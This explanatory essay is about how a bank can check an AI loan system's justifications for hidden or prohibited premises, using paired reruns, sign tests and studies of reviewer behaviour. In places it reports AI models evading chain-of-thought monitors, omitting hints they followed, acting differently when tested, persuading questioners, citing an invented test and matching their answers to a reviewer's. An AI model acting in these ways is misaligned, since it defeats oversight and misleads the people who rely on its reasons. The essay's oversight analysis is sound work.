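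Newer models can reveal less about their reasoning than older ones. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include incriminating information. The evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions. The company thinks the risk of evasion may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning, and many loan decisions probably fit that description.

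### Asking the system afterwards

A reviewer who suspects an omission could ask the system about it. Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, tried this with 11 models in December 2025. He gave them multiple-choice questions with a planted hint, such as a statement that a user who is usually right thinks the answer is B. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer, so a model that chose that answer had probably followed the hint.

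The models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of 1,908 baseline answers. Mehta then asked whether they had noticed any hints, suggested answers or metadata, and whether these had influenced their reasoning. They said they had noticed the hint in 99.4% of cases. When the models were told beforehand that their reasoning was being monitored, the rate of unprompted mentions was 21.8%, a difference from baseline that could easily be due to chance.

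The follow-up answers don't establish Mehta's conclusion that the models had seen the hints and chosen not to report them. They show that the models could identify a hint when a question directed them to it, but the hint was still in the conversation, so a model could have found it then by rereading the text. The question's wording also suggested there was something to find, and a model that tends to agree with its user may say yes for that reason alone. Mehta acknowledges this second problem.

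Mehta reports no control in which models were asked the same follow-up question when there had been no hint. A related test suggests that false confirmations could be common. When he instructed models to check for hints before answering, they reported one in 68.2% of 220 questions that contained none.

A model may also notice a hint without being influenced by it. Across the baseline and monitored conditions, the models didn't mention the hint in 3,008 answers, but only 382 of those (about 13%) matched the hint. In the other 87%, the hint hadn't determined the answer, so leaving it out wasn't necessarily misleading. The 382 are the cases most like the bank's problem, but the paper's figures for them conflict with its overall results. Its breakdown of outcomes counts 317 of them as denials in the follow-up, but there can't have been more than a few dozen denials if about 99% of all the follow-up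 answers were confirmations. Perhaps some models admitted noticing the hint but denied that it had influenced them, but the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. The rate of mentions is also uncertain, because Mehta counted them by matching keywords and had nobody check the results.

Asking the bank's system whether an applicant's sex affected its decision might produce the opposite error. *Don't Ask* (2026) cites evidence that models' answers to questionnaires shift towards what is socially desirable when the models can detect that they are being assessed. For a lender's system, the socially desirable answer to that question is obviously no.

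The bank could make follow-up questions more informative by adding controls. *Latent Introspection* (2026) studied whether models can detect changes that researchers make to their internal activity. Because such a change might make a model say yes to everything, the researchers also asked questions whose correct answer was always yes or always no. Similarly, the bank could ask its system whether it had considered an applicant's college when the file didn't list one. If the system often said yes, a yes about the women's college would be weak evidence. Even if it rarely did, its answers would be useful leads but wouldn't show what had caused a decision.

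Telling models in advance to disclose hints may also make them follow misleading ones more often. In Mehta's main experiment, models told to look for hints reported every one. But in a smaller experiment, the same instruction raised the share of answers that followed the misleading hint from 29.5% to 53.2%, and accuracy fell from 43.6% to 27.7%. The questions weren't matched across conditions, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the change. A bank that tells its system to report any sign of an applicant's sex should at least check that the instruction doesn't make the system rely more on the applicant's sex.

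### Running the same file twice

The bank can find out whether the college affects the decision without asking the system anything. It can run a file, change only the college, run the file again and compare the decisions. This works even if the bank rents the model and can't see inside it.

A reviewer can't do the same by reading one file after another, because the real applicants differ in many ways at once. Biewer, Baum and colleagues (2023) make this point with an imaginary university employee who has to watch for unfair scores among applicants to a PhD programme. They propose software that compares the system's treatment of similar cases for her. In their definition, a system passes if

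difference between outputs ≤ f(difference between inputs)

for every pair of cases compared, where the function f sets how much the output may change for a given change in the input. Someone has to decide which differences count. If the bank's rules say that the choice of college should count for nothing, two files that differ only in the college are zero apart, and f should allow no difference in the decision.

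One pair isn't enough, because a language model can give different answers to the same file on different runs. Suppose the bank takes 200 applications for larger loans from graduates of women's colleges and makes a copy of each, with the college changed to a mixed one of similar standing. These are the invented results.

| Decisions on the two versions | Pairs |
|---|---|
| The same | 178 |
| Refused with the women's college, approved with the mixed one | 18 |
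| Approved with the women's college, refused with the mixed one | 4 |

The *sign test* uses only the 22 pairs in which the decision changed. If the college made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way, like a fair coin toss. The test calculates the probability that 22 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 18 to 4.

There are 2²² = 4,194,304 equally likely sequences of 22 tosses. The number of sequences with 18, 19, 20, 21 or 22 heads is

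7,315 + 1,540 + 231 + 22 + 1 = 9,109

The same number of sequences have 18 or more tails, which makes 18,218 in all. The probability is therefore

p = 18,218 ÷ 4,194,304 ≈ 0.0043

If the college had no effect, a split this uneven would occur in about one test in 230. The bank should count uneven splits in both directions because it can't assume which way a bias will go. Arcuschin and colleagues found unstated gender biases only in favour of women. They used McNemar's test, which applies the same reasoning to flipped pairs.

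The p-value measures how surprising the split is, not the size of the effect. Across the 200 pairs, applications with the women's college received 14 fewer approvals, a difference of 7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2.5 to 11.5 points. The bank can then read the letters for the 22 flipped pairs. If they rarely mention the college, the bank has found a premise that affected decisions and that reviewers had no way of seeing.

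The choice of files affects the result. Some applicants, like the small-loan applicant with debts at 52%, will be refused whichever college they attended, so a test full of their files would find almost no flips. The bank should include plenty of files that could go either way, but then the 7 points will apply only to those files, not to its applicants as a whole.

The result also doesn't identify which women were refused because of their college. Some of the 18 flips, like the 4 in the other direction, may be ordinary variation between runs. To investigate one woman's refusal, the bank would have to run each version of her file many times and compare the approval rates.

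### What paired reruns miss

The bank can test only the features it thinks of. If nobody suspects that the system marks people down for a gap in employment, which may stand in for motherhood, swapping colleges won't reveal it. Arcuschin and colleagues had a language model propose features to test, which turned up some that earlier studies of bias hadn't looked for, such as the formality of an application's wording. Their method also found 34 of 40 biases that they had secretly planted in a model. They had thought of those biases themselves, so the method may do worse on others.

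A system can also use a feature that both versions of the file reveal. If the applicant's first name is Emily, a system that penalises women may refuse her both before and after the bank changes her college. Because the decision stayed the same, the bank could wrongly conclude that her sex played no part. It would need a further test that changed her name, her college and every other sign of her sex together. That test could detect sex discrimination, but it couldn't show which signs the system had used.

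Changing one feature can also make a file unrealistic. The copy may say that a woman attended a mixed college but still list her scholarship from the women's college in the original, and the contradiction may affect the system's output. In one of Arcuschin and colleagues' pairs, an applicant named Miguel Garcia had a Hindu affiliation, which is possible but unusual. The researchers used a language model to screen out features that couldn't be changed cleanly, and it removed 42% of those proposed. Some flawed pairs probably still got through.

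Even a clean pair doesn't show why the college mattered. The system might associate the college with women, or it might have learned that the college's graduates repay late. Swapping one mixed college for another would show how sensitive the system is to colleges in general. The bank's policy prohibits the premise either way, but the reason affects how the bank should fix the system.

Detecting a small effect takes far more than 200 pairs. If 8 decisions had flipped against the women's college and 4 the other way, the net effect would have been 2 points, about the size of the gender biases in Arcuschin and colleagues' loan tests. The sign test would have given p ≈ 0.39, so the bank couldn't have told the effect from chance. If the bank tests many features, some will look significant by luck. The usual correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of features tested. If the college had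 been one of twelve, the threshold would have been 0.0042, and even the split of 18 to 4 would have narrowly failed.

A system may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Biewer and colleagues describe how diesel cars passed emissions checks for years because their software identified the official test drive and turned down the emissions cleaning at other times. A bank that submits 200 nearly identical pairs in one afternoon gives its system, or its supplier, a similar chance to detect the test. The bank would learn more by spreading the pairs over several weeks of ordinary applications and intercepting them as it does seeded files.

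## What to show the reviewer

A bank can use paired reruns to find premises its system's letters leave out. For the premises the letters do state, it still has to decide what to show the reviewer. It could show the decision alone or with reasons. If it includes reasons, it also has to choose their length and layout, and whether to add sources and a confidence figure. Researchers have tested all of these choices, but they usually counted how often people rejected wrong answers, not how often they noticed bad premises.

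### With or without a written rationale

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 228 evaluators screened 48 real entries to a social-impact competition. Some evaluators worked without AI, some saw only an AI system's recommendation, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale. The study used an independent expert panel's verdicts as the standard.

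*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), a trade-press article that quotes the researchers' paper, reports that recommendations improved evaluators' decisions only when they came without rationales. Evaluators nevertheless followed recommendations with rationales more often. They were particularly likely to follow a rationale that argued for rejection, so they turned down more proposals that the panel would have advanced. The researchers think people read the rationale instead of checking the proposal themselves.

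An expert panel can be wrong about an unconventional idea, so some of these "wrongful" rejections may have been sensible. But the asymmetry should worry a bank, because refusals are the decisions that most need a written justification. A reviewer who reads a fluent explanation of why the applicant with debts at 40% is a poor risk may never check the policy and see that she qualifies.

A bank might try to avoid the problem by having its system write in a dry tone. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of tone on 320 people, who judged whether someone earned above a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. One group saw only the prediction, and the others also saw an explanation that was neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive.

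Accuracy was about the same in every group, and only the neutral explanations made people follow the AI significantly more often than the prediction alone did. The researchers had expected persuasive explanations to make people follow the AI more and judge less accurately. The extremely persuasive ones used exaggerated language, which may have put readers off. In an exploratory analysis, much of the extra reliance on explained predictions came from cases where the prediction was wrong. Credit letters are usually neutral in tone, so their dry style doesn't protect reviewers from relying on them too much.

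### Explanations that the reader can check

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that explanations seemed to make people worse at catching errors on one task but helped them on another.

The first task used visual puzzles in which one panel of a grid is missing. In a preliminary study, 27 students answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and once more after seeing its explanation. The AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. The explanation did not raise it further (48.8%) but made them more confident.

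In the main studies, each participant saw one kind of support and worked through ten problems. The AI was wrong on four of them. The second task used logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The table compares people who saw a written AI explanation with people who saw the probability the AI gave to each possible answer.

| Task | Support | Followed the AI when it was right | Corrected the AI when it was wrong |
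|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | Explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% |
| Visual puzzles | Probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% |
| LSAT logic | Explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| LSAT logic | Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% |

The puzzle result is weak evidence for replacing explanations with numbers. Each group had 20 people, so the two correction rates amount to 13 and 30 corrections out of 80. A test across all four kinds of support gave p = 0.055, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The groups also saw different systems' mistakes, because the explanations came from the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the probabilities from a network trained on this type of puzzle. One system's errors may have been easier to spot.

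On the LSAT questions, people who saw AI explanations answered 72.5% correctly, against 48.5% for people who saw only the AI's answer and 55.5% for people who saw expert-written explanations. The group with AI explanations also corrected the most errors. The paper gives the same test statistic for accuracy and corrections, which may be a slip, so the result for corrections is less certain than the one for accuracy.

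Cohen and colleagues suggest that people can compare a verbal argument directly with a verbal question, but have to translate an explanation of a visual puzzle back into shapes. This is only a plausible guess, because the tasks also differed in other ways, including the model. If it is right, a loan letter should be more like the LSAT, since a reviewer can compare "her debts are 52% of her income" with the payslips. But the LSAT participants had everything they needed on the page, and a reviewer may not know outside facts, such as which colleges admit only women.

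### Longer reasoning

Many AI products now show some of the model's reasoning as well as its answer. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) tested whether the amount of reasoning shown matters. They had 752 people act as hiring managers and predict which candidates a company would hire. Participants saw no reasoning from the AI, brief reasoning, or extensive reasoning.

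In the first 20 rounds, people and the AI had the same ratings of each candidate's education and experience. In the next 20, people also had a rating of personality fit, which mattered more to the outcome than either of the other two. The researchers told them that the AI didn't have this rating. A bank's reviewer is in a similar position when she knows about a rule that the system hasn't taken into account.

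| Reasoning shown | Agreement with the AI, same information | Agreement with the AI, extra information | Accuracy gained from the extra information |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

People who saw reasoning deferred more to an AI they knew was missing something important, even though they had already made their own decision on each candidate. The last column probably exaggerates the harm. When people had no extra information, following the AI more made them slightly more accurate, so the groups that saw reasoning started from higher accuracy and had less to gain.

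Brief reasoning had nearly as much effect as extensive reasoning, so a bank can't expect to make its reviewers more independent by cutting the system's letters from a page to a paragraph. The experiment doesn't show whether a bad premise is harder to spot in a long letter than in a short one, because the extensive version only added two more arguments for the same recommendation. But a letter with twelve reasons gives the reviewer more to check than one with three, and that alone is a good reason to keep letters short.

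### Plain steps and plans

*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) comes closer to the premise check, because its 50 participants were asked to find faults in reasoning. They read solutions to arithmetic, factual and logic problems in six formats. GPT-5 wrote the solutions, and the researchers kept only problems that it solved correctly in every format, then planted a single error in some of the solutions. The error was either a miscalculation or an incorrect premise, meaning a fact or assumption that contradicted the problem or an earlier step.

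| Format | Preferred overall | False alarms on sound reasoning | Planted errors located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer without worked reasoning | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain steps | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Most common answer from several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Series of smaller questions | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| General template, then solution | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

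Participants liked the plan format best but did much worse with it than with plain steps. They most often chose the series of smaller questions as the best format for locating errors, but that format produced the most false alarms. A bank that asked its reviewers which layout they wanted could easily end up with a worse one.

The false-alarm rates are less reliable than they look because each participant judged each format once in this part of the study, and only some of those solutions were sound. Rates of 7.7% and 19.2% would correspond to two and five false alarms in 26 judgements, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The difference in locating errors, 95.5% against 57.1%, is much harder to explain by chance.

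If the false-alarm rates held at a bank with 980 sound justifications to review, reviewers would wrongly flag about 75 of them when shown plain steps and about 188 when shown plans. Chen and colleagues found something similar in AI models they tested as overseers of restaurant recommendations. Elaborate accounts of how a recommendation was made led some models to confidently reject correct recommendations, though they didn't make the models miss errors.

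A plan may cause problems for the reviewer because it adds statements that aren't premises. "First establish the applicant's capacity to repay, then consider her background" gives the reviewer something extra to object to and makes the college look like an expected part of the assessment. Lim and colleagues' experiment can't confirm this because the formats differed in length, wording and structure. Their main results also combine miscalculations with incorrect premises, and the experiment included no premises that were true but prohibited.

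### Sources and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions and answers from an invented AI system. Each answer was right or wrong, with or without an explanation, and with or without links to sources.

Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources made them rely less on wrong answers and more on right ones, though the increase was smaller than with explanations. Sources are therefore the most promising feature a bank could add to a letter, at least for factual errors.

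Links to sources should also help with unsupported premises. If the bank requires a link from every claim to a document in the applicant's file, the sentence about layoffs at her employer will have either no link or a link to a page that doesn't mention layoffs. Kim and colleagues cite research showing that AI search engines often attach sources that don't support what they write, and another study in which people rarely clicked on the links. The bank could print the relevant line of the document next to each claim so that the reviewer doesn't have to open the document.

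Showing the reviewer sources may do harm when a premise is prohibited. The statements that the applicant attended a women's college and that its graduates repay late more often both have reliable sources. A reviewer who opens both documents will find that the letter is accurate, and she may approve it with more confidence than if she had checked nothing. Kim and colleagues found that people who saw sources were more confident in their answers and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question.

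People also relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself than when the explanation was consistent or missing. A bank that uses a second model to polish its letters may therefore be removing a useful warning. To expose contradictions, it could instead have the system justify the same decision twice and show the reviewer both letters. If a debt ratio is decisive in one letter and minor in the other, she has a reason to ask what else influenced the decision. Kim and colleagues studied contradictions within one answer, so pairs of letters may not work as well.

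### Confidence figures

A confidence score takes less time to read than a paragraph and contains no rhetoric, but it helps only if it is lower when the system is wrong. With language models, it often isn't. In the LSAT study, the model frequently gave very high probabilities to wrong answers, and people who saw those probabilities were no more accurate than people who saw only its answers.

Asking a model to rate its own confidence can be just as unhelpful. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested AI tools on court cases. On cases under modern statutes, the tools' accuracy fell but their average confidence stayed between 8.8 and 9.4 out of 10. Meta AI had the highest rate of high-confidence errors, at 31.7%, compared with 15.0% for Perplexity AI and 6.7% for ChatGPT. In one case, Meta AI overlooked that a court had recalled an earlier ruling on a point of law, and treated the point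 as settled. It rated its confidence 10 out of 10, although its legal premise no longer held.

Even a perfectly accurate confidence figure would not help the reviewer detect a premise about the college, because it would measure confidence in the outcome. The bank's policy requires refusal at 52%, so the system's confidence in that outcome should be close to 100%.

The same problem arises if the bank uses confidence to choose which files people read. Cohen and colleagues calculated that accuracy in the puzzle study would have been 69.5% if the AI's answer had been used whenever its preferred option was far enough ahead of the next, and the participant's answer otherwise. Participants who saw the probabilities achieved 60.5%. The calculation was done afterwards on the same responses, so the rule needs a fresh test, but it is a sensible way to reduce wrong outcomes. It would be a very poor way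 to detect impermissible premises, because it would send the doubtful files to reviewers and let clear refusals like the one at 52% through unread.

Showing the reviewer the system's confidence in each premise would be a little more useful. The system might report low confidence that an employer is about to lay off staff, but it would have no reason to report low confidence that the applicant attended the college.

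### Whether reviewers read the reasons at all

These choices matter only if reviewers read what the bank shows them. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) began as a study of trust and ended up investigating whether participants had read the explanations they were given. Participants predicted which university students would drop out, saw the AI's suggestion, usually with an explanation, and then answered again.

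In one explanation, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the incorrect option. 87% of the participants who saw that explanation did not follow the instruction. In 44.8% of all cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's explanation. At an ordinary reading speed of 240 words a minute, a person can read 20 words in five seconds.

Some of the 87% probably read the instruction but decided not to give an answer they knew was wrong. The instruction was also hidden in the easiest of the 15 cases, where every participant had already given the same answer as the AI. Spillner and colleagues concluded that the instruction was a poor test of whether people took the task seriously. The easy case makes the result more relevant to the bank, though, because a reviewer who has seen debts at 52% and a limit of 45% also agrees with the system before she reads its reasons. Across the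 whole study, people spent only about half as long on their second answer when the AI agreed with their first.

Spillner and colleagues also presented the same information in different ways. People took about twice as long over their second answer when the AI highlighted the important facts in the student's data, three times as long with a bar chart and four times as long with text, compared with those who saw no explanation. When the AI disagreed with them, those who saw text or a chart were also much more likely to change their answer.

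More reading time didn't reliably lead to better judgement. Among people with no experience of AI, those who saw text adopted the AI's answer in 76.7% of disagreements where it was right and 73.3% where it was wrong. They seem to have found the text convincing without being able to tell good suggestions from bad. People who had used AI before did better with text, adopting the AI's answer in 51.1% of disagreements where it was right and 36.9% where it was wrong. These comparisons are descriptive and split the participants into small groups, so the exact figures are weak evidence.

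A bank can log how long each letter stays open. A reviewer who approves a 200-word letter after four seconds hasn't read it, but one who approves it after a minute may have read every word and been persuaded.

### Arguments to accept and premises to check

If a bank took the worst of these results at face value and showed its reviewers decisions without reasons, they could not catch impermissible premises. The bank would still have to send the applicant its reasons, which nobody would have reviewed. Hiding the reasons may be better when reviewers are checking the outcome and can judge it from the file alone.

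The objection rules out showing the reviewer nothing, but it doesn't justify showing whatever the model writes. Kim and colleagues define a language model's explanation as an account of why its answer is correct, which may not be why the model gave that answer. Such an explanation is an argument for accepting the outcome.

Questioning the system can prompt more attempts to persuade. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* describes a study of management consultants who used a language model for strategic business decisions. When they tried to validate its output, it responded with appeals to logic, trust and emotion, and with large amounts of data they hadn't requested. A reviewer who queried the sentence about the college might similarly get a page of correct but irrelevant repayment statistics.

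The bank could instead show the reviewer a list of the letter's premises. For the woman with debts at 52%, the list might look like this.

| Premise | Evidence in the file | Policy clause that permits it |
|---|---|---|
| Her debts are 52% of her income | Payslips and loan statements | Debt limit of 45% |
| She attended a certain women's college | College record | |
| Graduates of that college repay late more often | Repayment data | |

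The middle column should expose unsupported premises, and the last should expose prohibited ones. Someone other than the system has to fill in the last column. A language model asked to name a clause for the college might well offer one about "stability of background", and the reviewer would again have to judge an argument. The bank could have its compliance staff keep a register of permitted premises, or it could have the reviewer enter the clause herself. The second option would take longer, but she would have to read the premise to do it.

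Adding a column that shows whether the refusal would stand without each premise could backfire. It would mark the college as making no difference, and a busy reviewer might skip it for that reason.

None of these experiments compared a letter with a list of this kind, and the nearest evidence is mixed. Of the formats Lim and colleagues tested, plain steps were the closest to a list, and people located planted errors best in them. But the bar charts in Goyal and colleagues' loan experiment were also lists of factors without an argument, and participants still missed the women's college as a proxy for sex. Charts can also persuade people. Spillner and colleagues' bar charts multiplied the odds that people would switch to the AI's answer by almost five, and text multiplied them by about six and a half, but both estimates are so uncertain that the two formats may be equally persuasive. A plain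 list would probably help reviewers find an unsupported claim. Most of any help it gave them in spotting a proxy would have to come from the column on permitted reasons, which neither the steps nor the charts had.

To test this, the bank could give one group of reviewers the letters, a second group the full lists, and a third group the lists without the policy column. The third group's results would show whether the layout or the column made the difference.

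## In what order to review, and what to do after a flag

A reviewer with a list of premises still has to choose what to check first. She will tend to start with the decision, because the bank has asked her to approve it, and once she agrees with the refusal at 52% she has little reason to be strict about the college. In a premise-first review, she considers the decision last.

### The premise-first procedure

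The procedure has six steps, shown here on the woman's file.

1. List the premises, including any that the justification assumes without stating. The letter states three: her debts, her college, and its graduates' record of late repayment. It also assumes that the bank's limit is 45%, and that other graduates' records are a reason to expect late payment from her.
2. Mark the source of each premise. The three stated premises all have documents behind them, and the limit comes from the lending policy. Nothing in her own file supports the assumption that she will repay as other graduates did.
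3. Compare each premise with the written rule. The rule forbids citing any feature that almost only one sex has, so the college fails.
4. Remove every premise that fails, and any that depends on it. The repayment statistic and the assumption drawn from it go out with the college.
5. Ask whether the remaining premises still support the outcome. Debts of 52% and a limit of 45% are enough for a refusal.
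6. Judge the outcome against the whole file. The reviewer now looks for anything the letter left out, such as a guarantor, if the policy makes an exception for applicants who have one.

Steps 4 and 5 make up the *removal test*. Its result depends on what is left.

| File | What is left without the college | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Small loan, debts at 52% | Debts above the limit | The refusal can stand |
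| Small loan, debts at 40% | Debts below the limit | The applicant qualifies |
| Larger loan with no fixed limit | Small savings, which permit a refusal but don't require one | Someone has to decide again |

The larger loan is the hardest case, because the reviewer can't tell how much the refusal depended on the savings. The person who makes the new decision should preferably not have read the letter, since biased explanations can keep influencing people after they are no longer shown.

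The removal test checks the argument in the letter, not the system that wrote it. At 52%, it shows that the argument supports refusal without the college. The system may still have counted the college, and only something like paired reruns can reveal whether it did.

Lumbroso (2026) argues in *Cybernetic and Epistemic* that an AI agent should state, for every consequential choice, the condition under which it would have chosen differently, in a form that a third party can test. This would make the test easier to apply. For the loan, the system might state that it would have approved the application with debts of 45% or less. The bank can then run a copy of the file with the debts lowered to 44%. If the system still refuses, the stated condition was false. Lumbroso accepts that a system can make up a condition, but a made-up condition can fail a test, and there is nothing to test if the system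 gives none. His examples of AI agents come from his own projects, and he presents them as illustrations, not controlled evidence.

### When the outcome survives

The refusal at 52% may stand, but deleting the sentence about the college isn't enough. If the system counted the college against the applicant, a letter that mentions only her debts would not give the accurate reasons that Regulation B's commentary requires.

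To redo the justification, the bank therefore has to make the decision again from the permitted premises. This takes about a minute when the limit is fixed. The reviewer compares 52% with 45%, refuses on that ground, and sends a letter giving the ground she actually used. The securities regulator in the *Chenery* case did much the same.

After a flag, the bank should also examine the system. It can search past letters for this college and others like it, and reopen the files closest to the limit first, because the premise is most likely to have changed those decisions. It also has to stop the system from using the college. Otherwise reviewers will have to keep striking out the same sentence, and eventually one of them will miss it.

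### Which steps have been tried on people

Experiments with people support some of these steps. Lim and colleagues' results with plain steps favour working from a list, and the effect of full disclosure in Goyal and colleagues' loan experiment suggests that a written rule naming proxies should help with step 3. Some of the same participants had trouble discounting one bar of the chart, so reviewers may find steps 4 and 5 difficult.

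The case for listing assumed premises, for the removal test as a whole and for leaving the outcome until last rests on reasoning, mainly from the evidence of belief bias. Researchers have tested the order of review more directly on the related question of whether people should reach their own decision before they see the AI's.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

*Cognitive forcing* means designing a task so that people have to think for themselves before or while they receive AI advice. In one common form, they record a judgement before seeing the advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) that such designs can reduce over-reliance on AI.

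A later trial with physicians was less encouraging. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 participants, 18 of them final-year medical students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's answer before classifying each sound. The other half classified the sound first, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. The AI's accuracy fell over four blocks of ten sounds, from 90% to 60%, then 50%, and finally 0%.

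In that last block, the group that judged first scored 52% and the group that saw the AI first scored 65%, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. There were only two possible answers and the AI was always wrong, so every mistake meant agreeing with the AI. People who had already recorded their own view still ended up doing so nearly half the time.

The result doesn't show that judging first does harm. The two groups performed about equally well across all four blocks. The gap in the last block is about one sound in ten, and a simple comparison using the published averages and spreads gives p ≈ 0.09. The groups' scores did change differently over the blocks (p = 0.037), but the researchers had also mismatched the sound and the picture in the last block as an extra sign of malfunction, so it is unclear what people were reacting to.

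The trial does show that recording a judgement offers little protection if people then abandon it. The judge-first group's unassisted accuracy held steady, but their confidence in those first judgements fell, and after seeing the AI's answers they did worse than they had alone. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that they doubted themselves instead of the system because they had read at the start that the AI was 96% accurate. Only 12.5% of all participants mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable.

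*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes another trial of review order, in which 70 US physicians worked through written cases. The physicians averaged 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when they gave theirs first, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The order had a clearer effect on the AI. When it was given a physician's list of three diagnoses, its own answer included all three in 48% of cases, against 3% when it went first. That analysis was exploratory and covered only 58 exchanges, but it suggests that a bank should hide its reviewer's first judgement from the system, which may otherwise write its justification to match.

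### Committing to premises instead of an outcome

Neither trial asked physicians to commit to reasons, and that matters a great deal for the woman's file. Suppose the reviewer reads the file before the letter, sees debts of 52% and writes "refuse". The system has also refused, so the reviewer has no prompt to go back to the reasons, and the agreement may make her more confident than if she had written nothing. Recording an outcome first helps mainly when it exposes a disagreement.

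If she had instead written down the reasons she would give, her list would have contained the debt figure and the limit. She could then have seen that the letter contains a third reason, even though the two decisions match, and she would have had to ask whether the rule permits it.

This has two drawbacks. Sound letters will also contain reasons the reviewer didn't think of, so she will spend time on many harmless additions. And a reviewer who thinks poorly of the college herself might put that opinion on her own list.

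The bank could also hide the decision while she rules on the letter's premises, but the debt figure reveals the refusal. Dividing the work between two reviewers might be better. One would see single premises from many files, in mixed order and without the applicants' other details, and rule only on whether the policy permits each one. The other would judge the decisions. The first reviewer would see the premise about the college without knowing whether the applicant qualified, so agreement with the outcome couldn't influence her ruling. But she would have to send back the premises that make sense only in context.

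A little evidence suggests that people learn more from an AI that asks for their reasons than from one that supplies answers. Bihorac reports a preprint on Chinese medical students, some of whom used an AI that asked them to explain their reasoning and gave no answers. A week after the researchers withdrew the tools, 24.6% of these students solved a difficult case, compared with 14.4% of those who could ask an AI for answers and 9% of those who had worked without AI. The study used a single case and did not test review.

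### Research that makes people surer of wrong answers

A reviewer who takes her time and looks things up can still confirm what the system told her. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, ran two experiments with people who knew that an AI model was usually but not always right.

In the first experiment, 192 people each took four two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They answered each question alone, talked to the model about it, and answered again. The researchers chose each person's four questions so that the model's direct answer was right on exactly three. The conversations raised people's accuracy from just above chance to 71%, below the 75% they would have scored by always accepting the model's direct answers.

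Half of them also read arguments the model had written for both options. This didn't significantly improve their accuracy overall, but they did better than the others on the questions where the model was wrong. That comparison was exploratory, but the result fits the idea that people look harder at an answer after seeing a case against it. A bank could try something similar by having its system write the best case for and against each premise.

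People answered correctly in 72 conversations where the model's direct answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the model just gave the right answer later in the conversation. In 40 others, participants got the model to contradict itself, pieced the answer together by questioning it in different ways, or both. Questioning can therefore work, but Recchia and colleagues point out that it would probably fail against a model whose mistakes were consistent with each other.

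The second experiment gave people far more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. For each question, they read the model's written answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half of them also received a list of questions, written by the model, for checking its answer. Those with the list got 73% right, and those without it got 74%. After their research, both groups were more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones.

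The lists may have failed because they followed the model's own account. When the model was wrong, experts thought that at least one of its six or so suggested questions would point towards the right answer, but often fewer than half of them would. A person working down the list would spend much of their time confirming true claims.

The bank's reviewer has the same problem with the college, because every source she looks up will confirm the letter.

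Research does help when a premise has no source. Bihorac describes a trial in which an AI wrongly suggested that a patient had the nerve disease ALS and cited an electromyogram, a test of muscle activity, that the physicians had never received. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI answers. Those with access to AI advice that contained planted errors like this one in three of six cases averaged 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those whose AI advice was accurate throughout. The scores don't show how many physicians noticed the invented test, but anyone who had tried to mark its source, as in step 2, would have found none.

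### Checks that could not have found the fault

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, recorded how 36 people checked the work of an AI coding agent they used to write short Python programs. On some tasks the agent's program had a *silent defect*, a mistake that the supplied tests didn't detect. Participants knew the tests covered only basic functions.

One program added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should then be zero. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't reveal it, and neither would a sensible test of cancelled charges.

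| What happened | Tasks with a silent defect |
|---|---|
| All tasks | 71 |
| Participant checked beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checks produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Participant recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Defect fixed, by any route | 28 |

Few people skipped checking altogether. In 23 tasks they made only general checks, such as asking the agent to look over its own code, and in five others they tested for plausible problems that weren't there. In another five they produced evidence of the defect but misread it. Of the misses with a recorded confidence rating, 79% had a rating of 4 or 5 out of 5.

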